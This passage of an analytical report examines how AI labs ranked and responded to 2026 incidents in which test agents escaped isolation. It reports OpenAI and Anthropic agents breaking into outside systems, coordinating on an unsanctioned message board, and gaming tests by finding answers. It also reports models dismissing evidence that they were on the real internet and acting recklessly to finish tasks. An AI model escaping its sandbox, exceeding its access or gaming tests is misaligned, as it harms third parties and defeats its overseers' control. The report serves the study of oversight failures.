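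The share also makes the ranking look worse than it is. The team tested the threats above the cutoff and fixed flaws there, so those flaws never caused incidents. If the team had fixed every severe flaw above the cutoff, all incidents would come from below it, and the share would be 100% even if there were only one incident.

The team therefore has to count the severe findings it fixed before release. If there were 14, it knows of 26 severe problems, and the share from below the cutoff is 5/26, or 19%, with an interval of about 7% to 39%. If the team found a flaw before release but failed to fix it, and it later caused an incident, the flaw should count only once.

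But adding all 14 assumes that each would have caused an incident that the company noticed. If a severe flaw has only a chance *x* of doing so during the period, the 14 fixes prevented about 14*x* incidents, and the corrected share is

5 / (12 + 14*x*)

The share is 19% if *x* is 1, 26% if *x* is 0.5, and close to the original 42% if *x* is near 0. The team should report the whole range, since it probably doesn't know *x*. The formula also assumes that *x* is the same above and below the cutoff. If the company watches its highly ranked products more closely, it will miss more incidents from low-ranked ones, and the calculated share will be too low. The team can check the result against a reserved random sample, because it finds the sampled flaws without waiting for an incident.

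### Agents that reached real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident says the agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to solve the tests, often by finding the answers instead of doing the work.

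*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. In a summary of the results, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board. The review covered the agents' behaviour, so it is of limited use for establishing how OpenAI had ranked the risk.

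Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but an error in the test environments, which an outside partner had built, left them connected.

No outside attacker directed the agents in any of these cases. A threat model that listed only attackers would have missed them all.

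### OpenAI's priorities before July 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the closest public document to a ranking. It sorts dangerous capabilities into tracked and research categories. OpenAI measures tracked capabilities closely and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. To be tracked, a capability must plausibly lead to severe harm that is measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

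The tracked categories were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Two other capabilities relevant to the incident were only research categories: undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

OpenAI had still listed much of the threat. Under cybersecurity, it warned that models able to get around sandboxes or monitoring, combined with long-range autonomy, could compromise its ability to manage every other risk. However, neither table of categories mentions cooperation between agents in separate tests, so OpenAI may not have listed that part of the threat.

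A capability's placement in a research category does not prove that OpenAI ranked it low. OpenAI may have put it there because it couldn't yet measure the capability well, and the framework still called for a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model with High cyber capabilities also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published before the incident, also covers loss of control alongside cyber offence and other major risks. Any low rank would be in OpenAI's unpublished internal plans for testing its research environments.

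OpenAI says it chose the controls on these environments according to its "understanding of the threat at the time". This shows that staff judged the risk, but not what score or rank they gave it. Their judgement may also have become outdated. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be more persistent and to work with other agents, and either change should trigger a review.

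The prototype was never intended for release, and only a small number of staff used it. The framework's safeguards for models with High cyber capabilities mostly apply to external deployment or large-scale internal use. A planner following those rules could reasonably have given more attention to products about to launch, though OpenAI's account doesn't show that one did. The incident also caused far less damage than the framework's definition of severe harm requires.

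### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The evidence that OpenAI failed to act on warnings is stronger. By late May, an internal team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test.

On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and made fixes, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

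Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This resembles the fault "ranked correctly but not acted on", but only the failure to act is documented. Responders could have let the test continue because they ranked the threat low, or because nobody had told them when to stop a test.

The decision of 27 June may not have been as bad as it looks in hindsight, because unusual network activity is less alarming in a test where agents are supposed to attack computers. A fair audit would give the alert to responders from another company, mixed with alerts from hacking tests that ended harmlessly.

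Opinions that people recorded before the incident don't have this problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, praised OpenAI for including misalignment during internal use, but called the direction of its safeguards "quite concerning/inadequate" and raised concerns about the cyber thresholds. The post is evidence that an informed outsider could see a weakness 15 months before the incident, though it did not forecast the incident itself.

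OpenAI also had near misses to learn from. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a case from April 2026 in which several agents were supposed to complete a workbook using only local files. When they had trouble sharing the files, one agent uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link. In October 2025, a model had uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it.

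Both cases involved agents finding an unplanned way around an obstacle, so an audit might have led OpenAI to rescore the risk before the summer. But OpenAI didn't publish the cases until September 2026, among six reports on behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, so it may not have known about the October case until the spring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes OpenAI's caution that the six reports aren't evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

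### Anthropic's priorities before and after its incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security programme that began in early April and took precedence over other work where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Staff tightened access to model weights and customer data, among other things, but Anthropic says the programme missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally used automation to review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

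Evaluations got less protection than other systems did. Calling this a ranking error is an inference, because Anthropic has not published a ranking from that period, and its word "missed" could mean either that nobody listed the threat or that planners scored it too low.

The record is clearer for the models' behaviour. In its later assessment, Anthropic says that biased reasoning led the models to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that recklessness made them willing to do harm to complete a task. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. It now says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences can be, which comes close to admitting that it had scored a known threat too low.

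Anthropic's tests had also never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since built one. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world because the models correctly said they were in a simulation before doing harm.

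The company also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after further analysis it gave more weight to the models' reasoning. An auditor who accepted the July explanation might have corrected the network settings without rescoring any threat that involved reckless behaviour.

Anthropic needed several attempts to count its incidents. It started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. It found three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. A team that estimates what share of incidents came from below its cutoff should report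 how it searched for incidents.

Anthropic has applied the lesson beyond the four cases. It paused higher-risk training environments as well as cybersecurity tests, and built classifiers to block escape attempts. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before each evaluation that the test environment is isolated and the task can be solved. These partners should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model it has no access.

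### New ratings, triggers and categories

Anthropic's published rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. The increase may not be a response to the incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report covers the period to 15 July, about a week before Anthropic began searching its transcripts.

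The same report contains a correction that looks more like the result of an audit. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for a large set of contractors' conversations for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological threats after disclosing the gap. The earlier rating was wrong because Anthropic hadn't noticed that the filters were off. A planner could make the same mistake in any score that depends on a filter or sandbox.

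OpenAI has changed some of its incident response rules and is developing severity levels for behaviour such as trying to get past a boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the uncertainty of 27 June. OpenAI also warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that people miss when they assess each weakness separately, which is a reason to change how teams score threats.

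To test its new monitoring, OpenAI replayed the July activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A September case is better evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the system needed to catch in the replay. When a model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

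Changes to the risk categories themselves are harder to establish. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it classified a model as Critical for cybersecurity for the first time (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no revised framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so there is no public evidence that long-range autonomy or undermining safeguards has become a tracked category.

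OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines include investigating misalignment incidents. Because these requirements would apply during training, they could cover a research prototype like the one behind most of the July activity, even if nobody plans to release it.

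OpenAI has also given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, Transluce, will check OpenAI's alignment evaluations for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its findings could help identify threats that OpenAI never listed, but an outside audit of the ranking would also need the testing priorities OpenAI had recorded before July.
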